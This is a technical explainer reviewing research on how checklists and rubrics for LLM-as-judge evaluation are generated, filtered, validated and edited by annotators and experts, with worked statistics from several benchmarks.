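*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama et al., 2025) compares six ways of generating a checklist from the request alone. GPT-4o wrote all the checklists, nearly 23,000 items in total, and eight judge models used them. The last two columns show the number of judges for which each method gave the best results.

| Method | What GPT-4o had to do | Average items (pairwise test) | Best in pairwise test | Best in direct scoring |
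|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Write precise, clearly relevant yes-or-no questions | 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Specify | Also consider the likely answers | 5.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Half length | Write half as many items as the baseline | 2.3 | 1 (tied) | 1 |
| One and a half length | Write 1.5 times as many | 7.0 | 1 (tied) | 2 |
| Self-refine | Criticise and rewrite the baseline list | 4.6 | 2 | 3 |
| TICK's prompt | Write two to eight items | 4.9 | 3 | 0 |

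The Specify prompt tends to produce content-bearing criteria. For the derivative of 2x² + 5x, the baseline checks whether the response applies the power rule correctly, while Specify checks whether it reaches 4x + 5. But no method was best for every judge, and TICK's prompt, the most frequent winner in one test, never won in the other. (Furuhashi and colleagues had to leave out the worked examples in TICK's prompt because the original paper doesn't give them.)

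In the pairwise test, each judge chose the better of two answers for 885 pairs on which human annotators agreed more than 90% of the time. Six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. In direct scoring, each judge scored 250 answers from five models on a scale of 1 to 5. Every judge's best and worst settings both used a checklist, so a badly chosen checklist method could give worse results than no checklist. The human scores in this test were also much less consistent, with reported correlations of 0.35 on easy tasks and 0.52 on hard ones.

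Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using a checklist only when the judge's verdicts were inconsistent. They ran each judge ten times without a checklist and added one if the verdicts varied by more than a set amount. In the pairwise test, this often beat both always using a checklist and never using one. The improvement was statistically significant in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and method, including all six for GPT-4o, but in none of the 48 combinations in direct scoring.

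These results come from using checklists to guide a judge. The judge marked each item "yes", "no" or "not applicable", then gave an overall verdict that didn't have to follow from the marks. The results therefore don't show how well the share of criteria met would work as a score.

### Items that pulled the judge away from people

To find out which items were responsible, Furuhashi and colleagues took the checklists that had moved a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, furthest from the human scores. They removed one item at a time and reran the judge. An item counted as "negative" if the judge came closer to the human scores without it. By this test, 42% of the items were negative in the pairwise data and 41% in direct scoring.

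Those shares are weaker evidence of a problem than they seem, because most of the effects were small. The researchers had also picked these checklists because the judge had done badly with them. Since the judge's scores vary from run to run, a second run would tend to look better whichever item was left out.

They then read the 204 negative items with the largest effects and found 87% reasonable. About three-quarters of these matched criteria that people had written. Furuhashi and colleagues take this as a sign that human scoring is inconsistent, because people write down one standard and then apply another. But a small judge can also misapply a good criterion or give it too much weight in its overall verdict, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

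Some items were unnecessary. One task was to name the programming language of a line of code. Qwen2.5-7B gave the answer the same top mark as the human raters when it had no checklist, but a lower mark when it had one. One checklist item was whether the response identified "printf" as characteristic of C. An answer that just said "C" would be complete but would fail this item.

In a separate comparison on the direct-scoring tasks, 104 of 158 generated items had a human-written counterpart, and 67 of 116 human-written items had a generated one. The items that only people wrote were mostly about the format of the output. (RubricBench, a benchmark built for such comparisons, found a substantial gap between the two kinds of rubric.)

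### Borrowing criteria from similar requests

*RubricRAG* gives the writing model physician-written criteria as examples. A search model finds the 20 HealthBench questions most similar to the new one, and their criteria go into the prompt. Qwen3-14B then writes criteria for the new question in the same style. The table shows results for 300 questions. Similarity is a small language model's rating of how closely each criterion matches the nearest one in the other list. The correlation is between answers' scores under the generated rubrics and their scores under the physicians' rubrics.

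| What the writing model had | Similarity to physicians' criteria | Correlation of scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 0.521 | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| Random examples | 0.548 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Similar examples | 0.558 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Similar examples, no reasoning step | 0.567 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Physicians' rubrics | – | 1 | 0.37 |

Much of the gain comes from giving the model any examples at all. Choosing similar ones adds a little more, and having the model write without reasoning first adds about the same amount. Training the model on physicians' rubrics, rather than giving it examples, made its wording more like theirs but lowered the similarity in meaning to 0.481.

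The labour request may explain why the average score was negative without examples. The model wrote five criteria with positive points and five with negative points, but all five negative ones describe merits instead of faults. One takes away five points if the answer "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". Each group adds up to 17 points, so a perfect answer would score 17 − 17 = 0. To get full marks, an answer would need every merit in the first group and none in the second, so it would have to commit faults such as playing down the urgency.

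With similar examples, the model made this mistake in only one of twelve criteria, and a perfect answer would score 47 of 57 points. The new list is also more practical, with criteria on monitoring mother and baby and on preparing for transport, but it is repetitive. Two criteria each award ten points for urging transfer to a better-equipped facility, and a third deducts ten points for failing to stress it. The same pattern held across the benchmark, where the share of human criteria without a close match fell from 56% to 41%, while the share of overlapping pairs within a generated list rose from 13% to 17%.

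Neither list mentions the umbilical cord or any treatment for it. Examples from other questions show the model what a good criterion looks like and which concerns physicians usually have, but they can't supply facts about this question unless the examples include a similar question that contains them. The method also needs a collection of human-written rubrics in the same field.

Similarity to the physicians' list is also an imperfect goal, because a model that copied the list perfectly would copy an apparent contradiction. The list awards seven points for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labour, but deducts ten for recommending light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions.

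### Tying each criterion to the request

Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, try to prevent invented requirements by making every checklist item include an exact quotation from the task's instruction. They use the checklists to grade agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) from logs of what each agent did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes each checklist from the instruction and the official tests that decide whether a run passes. A program then checks that the quoted words occur in the instruction and that any official test an item refers to exists. The writing model sees no runs, results or reference solution, and the checklist stays fixed once written. The model wrote 713 items for 87 tasks, with a median of eight per task.

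A judge model marks each item "yes" or "no", or abstains if the log doesn't contain enough evidence. The score is the share of "yes" marks among the items it doesn't abstain on. When five annotators compared runs of the same task, this score matched their preferences 73% of the time, compared with 69% for TICK and 61% for a single overall mark from the judge.

It also separated successful runs from failed ones somewhat better. The probability that a successful run outscored a failed one, counting ties as half, was 0.69, against 0.60 for TICK and 0.62 for the overall mark. The advantage over the overall mark is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the difference on identical runs just included zero. The advantage over TICK may not be due to the quotations, because the writing model had also read the official tests, which cover 82% of the items. Qin and colleagues did not test a version without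 quotations.

For the labour request, a criterion against advice that depends on surgery at the post could quote "they don't have advanced equipment or a surgery unit". But the criterion about raising the hips could quote only the word "complications", and so could a criterion with dangerous advice about the cord. The program would accept both of these because it checks only that the quoted words are in the request, not that the criterion is true or follows from them.

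The method suits tasks whose instructions state what is required, but even those instructions may omit something important. In a test on repairs to real software, the successful and failed runs got the same score in 58 of 74 pairs. In one pair, both runs met all three criteria taken from the problem description, and only the official tests showed which repair worked.

### Writing criteria before reading the answers

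Qin and colleagues fix the list before looking at any run so that a particular agent's actions can't influence it. The same argument applies to ordinary answers. Someone who has just read a good answer about labour may turn its contents into requirements and overlook what it left out. If every answer had its own list, two systems' scores would also measure different things. A list fixed in advance avoids both problems and can be used to grade new systems later without being rewritten.

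Some methods, however, use the answers. One variant of *Check-Eval* (2024), a different method from CheckEval, is guided by the candidate text, and *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025) also uses the answers to build its lists.

Writers who see answers first mainly gain knowledge of actual mistakes. The physicians' rubric for the labour request penalises steam inhalation with eucalyptus or neem for a fever, and a manoeuvre that a woman in labour can't perform on herself. Few people would be likely to list these faults without having seen them in an answer. The penalties that Qwen3-14B wrote in advance are much more general, such as one for "vague or overly technical advice". An answer may lose no points for an error that the model didn't foresee. A writer who hasn't seen any answers also can't tell which criteria every system will meet, and those criteria don't help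 separate good systems from bad.

As a compromise, the contrastive approach described by Zhou and Tan uses practice answers. A program first generates answers of varying quality, usually with weaker models, and the writing model derives criteria from the differences. The criteria can still be finalized before the real grading starts. In Zhou and Tan's test on 100 pairs, this approach scored the preferred answer higher 70 times, compared with 75 for TICK. The sample is too small to show that TICK is better, but the result is no evidence that the practice answers helped. Weaker models may also make different mistakes from the systems under test, and using those systems' own answers for practice would again risk fitting the criteria to them.

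## What does the self-evaluation filter catch, and what does it miss?

A model that turns a long article into seventy criteria will sometimes write one that the article doesn't support. The self-evaluation filter in DeepResearch Bench II checks for such criteria by scoring the source article against the rubric, in the same way that the systems will be scored later. If a criterion requires a figure of 4.8% and the article never gives it, the article fails that criterion.

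Li and colleagues run their ordinary evaluation script on the article. The judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, returns a verdict on each criterion with a short reason and the supporting sentence. The article must meet 90% of the recall criteria and 90% of the analysis criteria. If it falls short on either, the drafting model writes a new task and a new rubric, and the test repeats. Grading a report costs about 25 cents per task, so extra rounds are cheap.

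Presentation criteria, about 8% of the finished rubrics, have no effect on the decision. Exempting them is reasonable because the article was not written to fit the task's format. The sample task on memory circuits, for instance, requires a written survey in a fixed order followed by a table with exactly 13 rows. But the exemption leaves these criteria with no automatic check.

### What a 90% threshold lets through

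The finished rubrics average 53 recall criteria and 13 analysis criteria. A draft of that size can pass with up to five failed recall criteria, since 48 of 53 is 90.6% and 47 of 53 is 88.7%. It can pass with only one failed analysis criterion, since 12 of 13 is 92.3% and 11 of 13 is 84.6%. If a draft has nine or fewer analysis criteria, a single failure among them is enough to reject it, and the memory-circuit sample has only seven.

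The filter accepts or rejects a draft as a whole. Li and colleagues don't mention deleting the failed criteria from a draft that passes, so six known failures per task could reach the annotators, or nearly 800 across the 132 tasks. It would be easy to give the annotators a list of these failures.

Other unsupported criteria survive because the judge model misses them. A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how many. Suppose that a share p of the recall criteria have no support in the article, and that the judge wrongly passes a share f of those. Suppose also that it makes no other mistakes. Then

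share of criteria that fail = p · (1 − f)

share that pass unnoticed = p · f

With 53 criteria and p = 15%, eight are unsupported. If f = 25%, the judge catches six of them on average and misses two. Six failures are enough to reject the draft, but the judge will sometimes catch five or fewer, and then all eight stay in it.

A rejected draft also leads to another attempt. If each flawed draft has a chance q of passing, the chance that at least one of k such drafts passes is

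1 − (1 − q)^k

The table gives this chance for one draft and for five, assuming that every draft is equally flawed and the judge's mistakes are independent.

| Unsupported criteria (of 53) | One draft, f = 25% | Five drafts, f = 25% | One draft, f = 50% | Five drafts, f = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 82% | over 99% | 98% | over 99% |
| 8 | 32% | 86% | 86% | over 99% |
| 10 | 8% | 33% | 62% | 99% |
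| 12 | 1% | 7% | 39% | 91% |

So the filter is good at stopping badly flawed drafts if the judge is reliable, but much worse at stopping moderately flawed ones. Li and colleagues don't report p, f, or how many drafts the filter rejected. They could estimate f by planting false criteria in a draft and counting how many the judge passes.

The five-draft columns describe an article for which the model never produces a good draft. Usually it will produce some, and extra rounds give those more chances to be accepted too. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models this situation with easy and hard tasks and a verifier that makes mistakes. Suppose that good drafts always pass the filter and flawed ones pass 32% of the time. If 80% of the drafts for an easy article are good, only 7% of the accepted drafts are flawed. If 20% of the drafts for a hard article are good, 56% of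 the accepted drafts are flawed. Allowing more rounds doesn't change either percentage, because the process stops at the first draft that passes. But needing more rounds suggests that an article is hard, so annotators should be more suspicious of a rubric that took five attempts than of one that passed on the first.

The judge can also fail a criterion that the article does support. In a test on ten reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human annotators on 91.75% of verdicts, so some such errors are likely. If it wrongly failed 5% of supported criteria, the filter would reject about 18% of flawless drafts of average size, mostly because of the tight limit on analysis.

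### Faithful to the article, but wrong for the task

The filter tests only whether the article supports each criterion, not whether an answer to the task needs it. The 38 bibliography entries in the van Mensch sample come from the source, so even the one-page item in *Museological News* would count in the draft's favour.

Trivial criteria can even let a bad draft pass. If an article fails seven of 53 recall criteria, it scores 86.8% and the drafting model has to start again. If the rubric had 17 more criteria for bibliography entries, and the article met them all, it would score 63 out of 70, or exactly 90%, and pass with the same seven failures.

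Omissions don't affect the score, because the judge grades only the criteria in the rubric. A rubric that ignored van Mensch's theories could still score 100%. Checks that look at criteria one by one have the same weakness. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) reports a test in which rubrics lost an average of 7.3 criteria. The remaining criteria still looked sound individually, and only the mix of criteria had changed.

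The filter also favours vague wording. An article can more easily meet "Gave reasons for labor loss" than a criterion that states the reason, because the vague version contains less that could be wrong, so a vaguer draft is more likely to pass when the drafting model tries again. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives one example in which an underspecified criterion lets an incorrect answer pass, and another in which a missing criterion leaves a factual error unchecked.

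Some systems ask a model whether each criterion is necessary and whether the rubric is complete. *Rubricon* uses an "inverse test", in which the model checks whether an answer could reach the right conclusion by another valid route and still fail the criterion. If so, the model drops the criterion, lowers its importance or rewords it to allow any valid route. The model also looks for missing facts, thresholds, caveats and safety issues, and adds a criterion if the current rubric wouldn't penalise leaving them out. These are the right things to check, but the results depend on how well a model can judge a criterion by reading it.

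### When the judge repeats the drafting model's mistake

Li and colleagues give two versions of their criterion about small cities. In the protocol, labor loss "is due to" job-structure mismatch, while in the drafting prompt, a mismatch in occupational structure is "a key reason" for it. An article that lists mismatch among several causes supports the second version but not the first. If the drafting model treats the two as equivalent, a judge model with similar tendencies may do the same and pass the false criterion.

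The two models are more likely to make the same mistake if they are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer substantially more often if they shared a developer or base architecture, or if they were individually more accurate. Using a judge from another developer should therefore reduce shared mistakes, but not eliminate them. Li and colleagues don't name their drafting model, so it's unclear how closely it is related to Gemini. Even a different type of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and decision models, which are a cheaper and faster alternative, though disagreement among the human raters may explain part of the overlap.

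Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured false passes with criteria that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. Some judges were more than 50% more likely to mark a failed criterion as passed when they had written the answer themselves. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced this bias but didn't remove it. The result shows that precise wording alone doesn't make a judge impartial, though it doesn't transfer directly to the filter, where an expert wrote the text and a model wrote the criteria.

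Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote removes random errors, but it can make the results worse because it reinforces any mistake the judge makes more than half the time. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), 40% of the candidate answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of those. Of the wrong answers, 60% are deceptive, and the verifier accepts each of these 75% of the time. It almost never accepts the rest. With a single check, 56% of the accepted answers are correct. With a majority vote over very many checks, this falls to 50%, because the vote accepts nearly all the deceptive answers.

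### Testing criteria on real answers

A draft rubric can also be tried on answers from several systems. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses such answers to find criteria that judges can't apply consistently and criteria that do little to separate the systems.

Their first step gives each criterion a measurability score:

measurability = (1 + answers on which all judges agree) / (2 + all answers graded)

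The added constants keep a criterion from scoring highly on very little evidence. At the strictest setting, a criterion needs a score of 0.80. If three judges grade 15 reports and agree on 13 of them, the criterion scores 14/17, or 0.82, and stays. If they agree on 12, it scores 0.76 and is removed. This can catch a vaguely worded criterion that the source article passes easily, because judges will often disagree about borderline answers.

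FinResearchBench II, an earlier financial benchmark, was stricter and required unanimity on every report. Chen and colleagues show that this penalises good criteria too. If each of K judges errs independently with probability ε, the chance that they agree on all of M reports is

[(1 − ε)^K + ε^K]^M

With three judges who each have an error rate of 4.5%, a criterion has about a 25% chance of surviving the filter for ten reports and a 6% chance for twenty. Adding systems to the benchmark would therefore eliminate most criteria, however well written they were.

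On a set of legal tasks, the measurability filter raised the judges' agreement with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second figure covers only the criteria that survived the filter, so the judges hadn't improved. The correlation between measurability and agreement with the human labels was only 0.13. The judges passed between 56% and 63% of the items, compared with 47% for people, so they often agreed on a verdict that was too lenient. Shared errors like these make a criterion look more reliable than it is. The method also needs at least three judges.

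The second step uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the systems are the test-takers and the criteria are the questions. The chance that a system with ability θ meets a criterion with difficulty b is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a·(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. The discrimination a sets how sharply P changes around that point. With a = 1, a system two units above the difficulty meets the criterion 88% of the time, and one two units below meets it 12% of the time. A larger a widens this gap.

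The formula also shows how much a criterion helps to measure a system's ability:

information = a² · P · (1 − P)

With a = 1, a criterion that a system meets half the time provides 0.25 units of information. One that it meets 98% of the time provides less than 0.02, because the verdict is nearly certain in advance. Information from different criteria adds up if their verdicts are independent once ability is known. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information, so a hundred criteria with 0.25 units each would give a standard error of 0.2.

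Chen and colleagues build a short rubric by repeatedly adding the criterion that contributes most, giving less credit for information at ability levels the rubric already measures well. On financial tasks that ask for a decision, 49 criteria chosen this way reached a correlation of 0.95 with a reference ranking based on separate criteria, while random selection needed 131. On tasks about evidence, their method needed 28 criteria and random selection needed 51.

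The estimates are rough because there are so few systems. A simpler model with the same discrimination for every criterion fitted five of the six data sets best, so most of the benefit probably comes from choosing criteria of suitable difficulty. The assumption that criteria are independent is doubtful, since a system that finds van Mensch's bibliography will meet dozens of them at once. The assumption of a single ability is also doubtful, since the system that was best at analysis in DeepResearch Bench II came third overall.

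A criterion can also be informative without being necessary. Criteria that check for trivial bibliography entries may separate systems very well. A medical rubric still needs to check that a patient in danger is told to call for help, even though every competent system may pass, which would make the criterion useless for ranking them. Chen and colleagues recommend removing criteria with negative discrimination, which strong systems fail more often than weak ones. Checking for these could expose a false figure that the filter missed, but their own fitting procedure forces discrimination to be positive, so it can't flag any criterion this way. The method also can't restore a subject that is missing from the original list.

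*From Structure to Validity* uses answers in a similar way when it splits a broad criterion into parts. It favours parts that distinguish between the answers, that different judges score consistently, and that don't duplicate one another.

### Testing a criterion on answers written for the purpose

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, test necessity more directly. Their system starts with a request and no criteria. In each round, a model proposes a new criterion or splits an old one, and the system tests the proposal on two pairs of answers:

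- For the first pair, a model writes a good answer that meets the new criterion, then makes the smallest edit that causes it to fail.
- For the second pair, the model writes the best answer it can that fails the criterion, then makes the smallest edit that causes it to pass.

All four answers must meet the existing criteria. A comparing model sees the request and the two answers in a pair, but not the rubric. The criterion stays only if, in both pairs, the comparing model prefers the answer that meets it.

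One example shows why the second pair is needed. The request is to pick the prime number from a short list, and the proposed criterion requires at least two separate reasoning steps. In the first pair, the edit removes the explanation, so the answer with two steps looks better. In the second pair, the original answer says that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting that explanation into two steps doesn't improve the answer, so the comparison is a tie and the system rejects the criterion.

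Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model could find a bad criterion just by reading the rubrics. They took 200 rubrics from each of three benchmarks and had Gemini 3.1 Pro add one plausible but harmful criterion to a copy of each. Two other models then had to pick the better rubric in each pair, using either the rubrics themselves or answers written to fit them. Random guessing would score 50%.

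| Comparing model | Basis for the choice | RubricBench | HealthBench | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Rubric texts | 72% | 40% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Answers | 84% | 91% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Rubric texts | 36% | 15% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Answers | 77% | 76% | 65% |

In five of the six tests on rubric texts, the models did worse than chance, tending to prefer the rubric with the harmful addition, perhaps because a longer list looks more thorough. This preference is a serious problem for any check that asks a model to read a criterion and say whether it belongs, including Rubricon's inverse test.

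The finished rubrics also picked the preferred answer more accurately, averaging 79.2% across nine standard test sets, compared with 71.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one step. Without the second pair, accuracy fell to 76.1%. Accuracy rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, while the rubrics kept growing.

Applying this method to DeepResearch Bench II would require a lot of text, since a rubric with 71 criteria would need 284 written or edited reports, each several pages long. The method also takes the request as given. The van Mensch task asks for a complete list of major works, so a model comparing answers might well prefer one that includes the one-page item. Because the system uses only the request and the model's own knowledge, it can add a missing requirement that follows from the request but may overlook one that only a specialist would know.

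The comparison is also weaker than self-evaluation at catching invented facts. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparing model can misjudge answers it can't verify. Suppose a criterion gave 2005 as the year van Mensch became a professor, when the source article gives 2006. A comparing model that couldn't verify the date might choose the answer with a specific year in both pairs and accept the criterion, but a judge with the article could find the right year.

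## What do annotators and experts each decide?

A draft rubric that passes the self-evaluation filter can still repeat criteria, include ones the task doesn't need and omit ones it does need. In DeepResearch Bench II, annotators first clean up the draft, and domain experts then refine it. The experts can change the task as well as the criteria.

Annotators officially check each draft against every rule in the protocol, including the rule that each criterion be essential. Any careful reader can see when a criterion combines two claims or names a topic without stating the content. But judging whether a fact is essential requires knowing what a good answer would contain, and the source articles range from a commentary on the Daodejing to the electrical contacts of high-speed trains.

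For recall criteria, the experts check that the information is essential or at least supports the answer, that it agrees with the source article, and that it is publicly available. Public availability matters because an author may have used interviews or a paid database, which a system that reads only the open web couldn't access. Accepting information that only supports the answer is looser than the protocol, which allows only essential information.

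An analysis criterion must require reasoning, not just lookup, and its conclusion must follow from the evidence and help answer the task. The wording rarely shows whether a criterion requires reasoning. For example, one criterion in the van Mensch sample requires the answer to explain that he counts as a "second-generation museologist" because he inherited Zbyněk Stránský's scientific framework and extended its methodology. A system that works this out from the two men's writings has done some analysis, but if the standard histories already give both the label and the reason, it only has to copy them. A museologist would know whether the histories do.

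For presentation, the experts check that the criteria match the format the task asks for and together encourage a coherent report suited to its reader. Li and colleagues concede that these criteria mainly assess formatting and layout, and that the benchmark hasn't achieved the goal of suiting reports to their readers.

### Five flaws and who could catch them

Li and colleagues don't report how many criteria either group deleted, reworded or added. But the two sample rubrics in their drafting prompt have flaws like those reviewers face, which give some idea of what each group could do.

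The simplest case is a duplicate. One van Mensch criterion requires the title and year of his dissertation, and another requires the same title and year as an entry in the list of works. An annotator who knows nothing about museums can merge the two. Other entries in the list only look like duplicates. A 1994 journal article has the same title as the dissertation, and three entries from 1992 begin "Museological research", but the page numbers show that these are separate publications. Someone who has read both the article and the dissertation should decide whether the article adds enough to deserve its own credit.

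A second criterion requires the answer to state that van Mensch "long served as a board member or advisor" of ICOFOM. An annotator should notice that this doesn't specify how long he served or in which role. The rubric already has a criterion for his presidency from 1989 to 1993, so a lenient judge model might pass an answer on both criteria when it mentions only the presidency. To reword the criterion properly, the annotator needs to know which post he held and when. The annotator can check the article, but if it is equally vague, only a specialist can supply these details.

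In the memory-circuit sample, the task and rubric contradict each other. The task asks for a trade-off summary of one or two sentences on each circuit, but a presentation criterion requires a one-sentence trade-off. An answer that uses two sentences per circuit follows the task's instructions and could still fail. An annotator can spot this by comparing the two texts, without knowing any electronics, and may well be more likely to notice it than an expert absorbed in the circuits.

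An analysis criterion in the same sample requires the answer to conclude with advice on which family of circuits suits which application, though the task never asks for it. An annotator can spot this mismatch, and can also see that the criterion uses one verdict to cover recommendations for three kinds of application. An expert has to decide whether a competent survey would naturally end with this advice. If it would, the reviewers should add a request for it to the task and split the criterion; otherwise, they should delete the criterion. The expert also has to judge whether the advice is sound, for example that designs built for extreme speed should use pre-amplifying circuits.

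The last flaw is that van Mensch's list of works breaks off partway through a title from 2004. An annotator will see that the title is incomplete and can look up the rest. But comparing the rubric with the article wouldn't reveal that later works are missing, because the extracted passage stops at the same point. Someone who knows van Mensch's career would notice immediately that they are missing.

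The annotators can therefore find most faults of form, but often have to pass the repair to an expert. Omissions are the hardest to find, because there is no faulty criterion to notice. The experts work last, and Li and colleagues do not describe a second cleaning or filter run after them, so a criterion that an expert adds may get less checking for atomic structure and clear wording than one the model wrote.

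### What NIST's assessors changed

The best direct evidence on how people edit machine-made lists comes from the 2024 retrieval contest at TREC. Its nuggets are shorter and simpler than most rubric criteria, but people edit them in much the same way. For some queries, Pradeep and colleagues gave NIST's assessors 30 draft nuggets per query, deliberately more than they would need, without marking which were important. The assessors used the relevant documents to add, delete and combine nuggets and decide which were vital. For other queries, they wrote up to 20 nuggets per query from scratch.

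Editing took about an hour per query, which Pradeep and colleagues take as a sign that the assessors weren't just approving what they saw. The edited lists were also less than half as long as the drafts, which supports this interpretation. The table compares the edited lists with the fully automatic lists for the same queries. The figures for vital nuggets per query are calculated by multiplying the published averages.

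| | Automatic, 36 queries | Edited, same 36 | Automatic, 20 queries | Handwritten, same 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuggets per query | 18.2 | 14.1 | 18.7 | 13.7 |
| Share marked vital | 66% | 61% | 70% | 59% |
| Vital nuggets per query | 12.0 | 8.6 | 13.1 | 8.1 |
| Average length (tokens) | 6.8 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 8.5 |

People were more selective than the model, whether or not they had a draft. They ended with about 14 nuggets, compared with the model's 18 or 19, and about a third fewer vital ones. The difference in vital nuggets affects the main score, which counts only those.

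For the query about African rulers and the triangular trade, the edited list kept word for word the model's sentence that the rulers' cooperation enabled the large-scale slave trade. A draft nugget described the rulers capturing and selling slaves, but the corresponding edited nugget mentions only selling. The edited list also has separate nuggets for the sale of war captives, criminals and debtors, all marked as useful but not vital. These edits narrowed some claims and separated others, much as annotators and experts do with criteria.

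To see whether such changes affect the results, Pradeep and colleagues ranked 45 entries to the contest under each method and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.8 means that the two methods rank nine pairs in ten in the same order.

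With each system's scores averaged over all the queries, the fully automatic method had a τ of 0.887 with the method in which people edited the nuggets and graded the answers. The two methods therefore put about 94% of pairs of systems in the same order. The automatic method's τ with the method in which people wrote the nuggets and graded the answers was 0.727, which means they agreed on about 86% of pairs.

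Part of this gap arises because the handwritten condition had only 20 queries, and averages over fewer queries are less stable. When Pradeep and colleagues used only 20 of the queries with edited nuggets, τ fell from 0.887 to 0.826, which accounts for 0.06 of the 0.16 difference and leaves 0.10. They suggest that assessors who edited may have stayed close to the model's draft, whereas those who wrote from scratch produced different-looking lists. The lengths in the table fit this explanation. Edited nuggets were about 3% longer than the automatic ones for the same queries, and handwritten nuggets were 18% longer. But the two conditions used different queries, which could also account for the remaining gap.

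On single queries, the methods agreed much less. The average τ within a query was between 0.36 and 0.54, depending on the condition and on whether the score counted all nuggets or only vital ones. For edited nuggets with the vital score, τ was 0.490, so the two methods ordered about a quarter of the system pairs differently. Averaging over many queries hides these disagreements when they don't consistently favour the same systems, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know why a system failed on one question.

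Human editing made the most difference at this level. When the model graded answers against the edited nuggets instead of its own, the average τ with the human verdicts rose from 0.490 to 0.662. A model did the grading in both cases, so the improvement comes from the list. The assessors' changes were large enough to alter which systems scored best on a given question, but the higher τ doesn't prove that the edited nuggets were better, because the human verdicts used the same edited list.

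### Other ways to divide the work

In three other benchmarks for research reports, people write the first draft of the criteria, though the role of models varies. Sharma and colleagues let no model write or suggest criteria for ResearchRubrics. *ICBCBench* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a financial benchmark organised by China's largest bank with more than 40 other institutions, uses a model to reorganise the experts' drafts. In *DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built mainly by staff of the search company Perplexity, experts draft the criteria in conversation with a model.

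| Benchmark | First draft | Revision | Final decision | Items per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench II | Model, from an expert's article | Annotators | Domain experts | 71 |
| ResearchRubrics | One person | A second person, together with the first | A third person | 26 |
| ICBCBench | Financial experts | GPT-5.4, then at least three more experts | Organisers | 12–16 |
| DRACO | Domain expert with a model | A second expert, then a test on a real system | A domain expert and an AI expert | 39 |

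In ResearchRubrics, three people work on each prompt and its criteria. The first writes them, the second gives the first feedback until they are both satisfied, and the third reviews the result independently and makes any last changes. Sharma and colleagues call all three experts, meaning people with a strong background in science or engineering who are good at designing tasks. They worked only on areas they knew, but they weren't necessarily specialists in them. Historical analysis is one of the largest categories, and a historian might have questioned criteria that a well-read engineer accepted.

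Their writers also had to consider points that the prompt doesn't mention. A large share of the criteria cover things a well-informed person would expect without having asked, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. The writers also weighted every criterion, so they could keep a useful detail without treating it as essential. The experts in DeepResearch Bench II can't assign weights, so they must either count a minor point in full or delete it.

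In ICBCBench, financial experts draft each rubric from the task, its analytical aims and sample reports. GPT-5.4 then edits the draft by improving its structure, dividing broad items and clarifying how to score them, and at least three further experts review the result. The judge model awards points on each item up to a total of 100, so the rubric isn't binary. This order is still useful for any kind of rubric, because the experts choose the content before they see a model's version. The risk is that the model changes the meaning as it tidies the wording, and the reviewers have to catch this. The risk is real, since agreement between judge models and people fell sharply when Sharma and colleagues had a model expand their finished criteria.

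For the same benchmark, Li, Tang and colleagues asked financial experts to score reports on topics they knew. Two experts scoring the same report differed by an average of 15.4 points out of 100, and when comparing two reports they agreed on the better one 71% of the time. The true disagreement was probably larger, because the researchers had first removed the cases in which the experts showed no consistency at all. The experts were scoring reports rather than choosing criteria, but both tasks require a view of what matters in a financial report. Specialists might well disagree about which criteria are essential too, which is a good reason to have several reviewers, as ICBCBench does.

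In DRACO, the first expert uses the model from the start, producing a draft over at least six exchanges with it. The second expert proposes changes, such as adding missing criteria, removing incorrect ones or abandoning the task. Zhong and colleagues then run a saturation test by having Perplexity's own research system attempt the task. If the system scores above 90%, they conclude that the task is too easy or the rubric too lenient, and send the task back to the first expert. This happened to about 45% of the tasks. In the final review, an in-house specialist and an AI expert sent about 10% of the rubrics back to the beginning.

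The self-evaluation filter in DeepResearch Bench II rejects a rubric when a text known to be good fails too much of it. The saturation test does the reverse, rejecting a rubric when a system passes too much of it, so neither test catches the problems that the other does. Suppose a rubric has 40 equally weighted criteria and the system meets 37, for a score of 92.5%. The rubric goes back to the expert. If the expert adds two criteria with wrong dates, the system will presumably fail both and score 37 out of 42, or 88.1%, and the rubric will pass. The saturation test also has no lower limit, so a very low score doesn't trigger a check for false or unreasonable criteria. The second expert and the final reviewers have to find those without a source article to compare them with.

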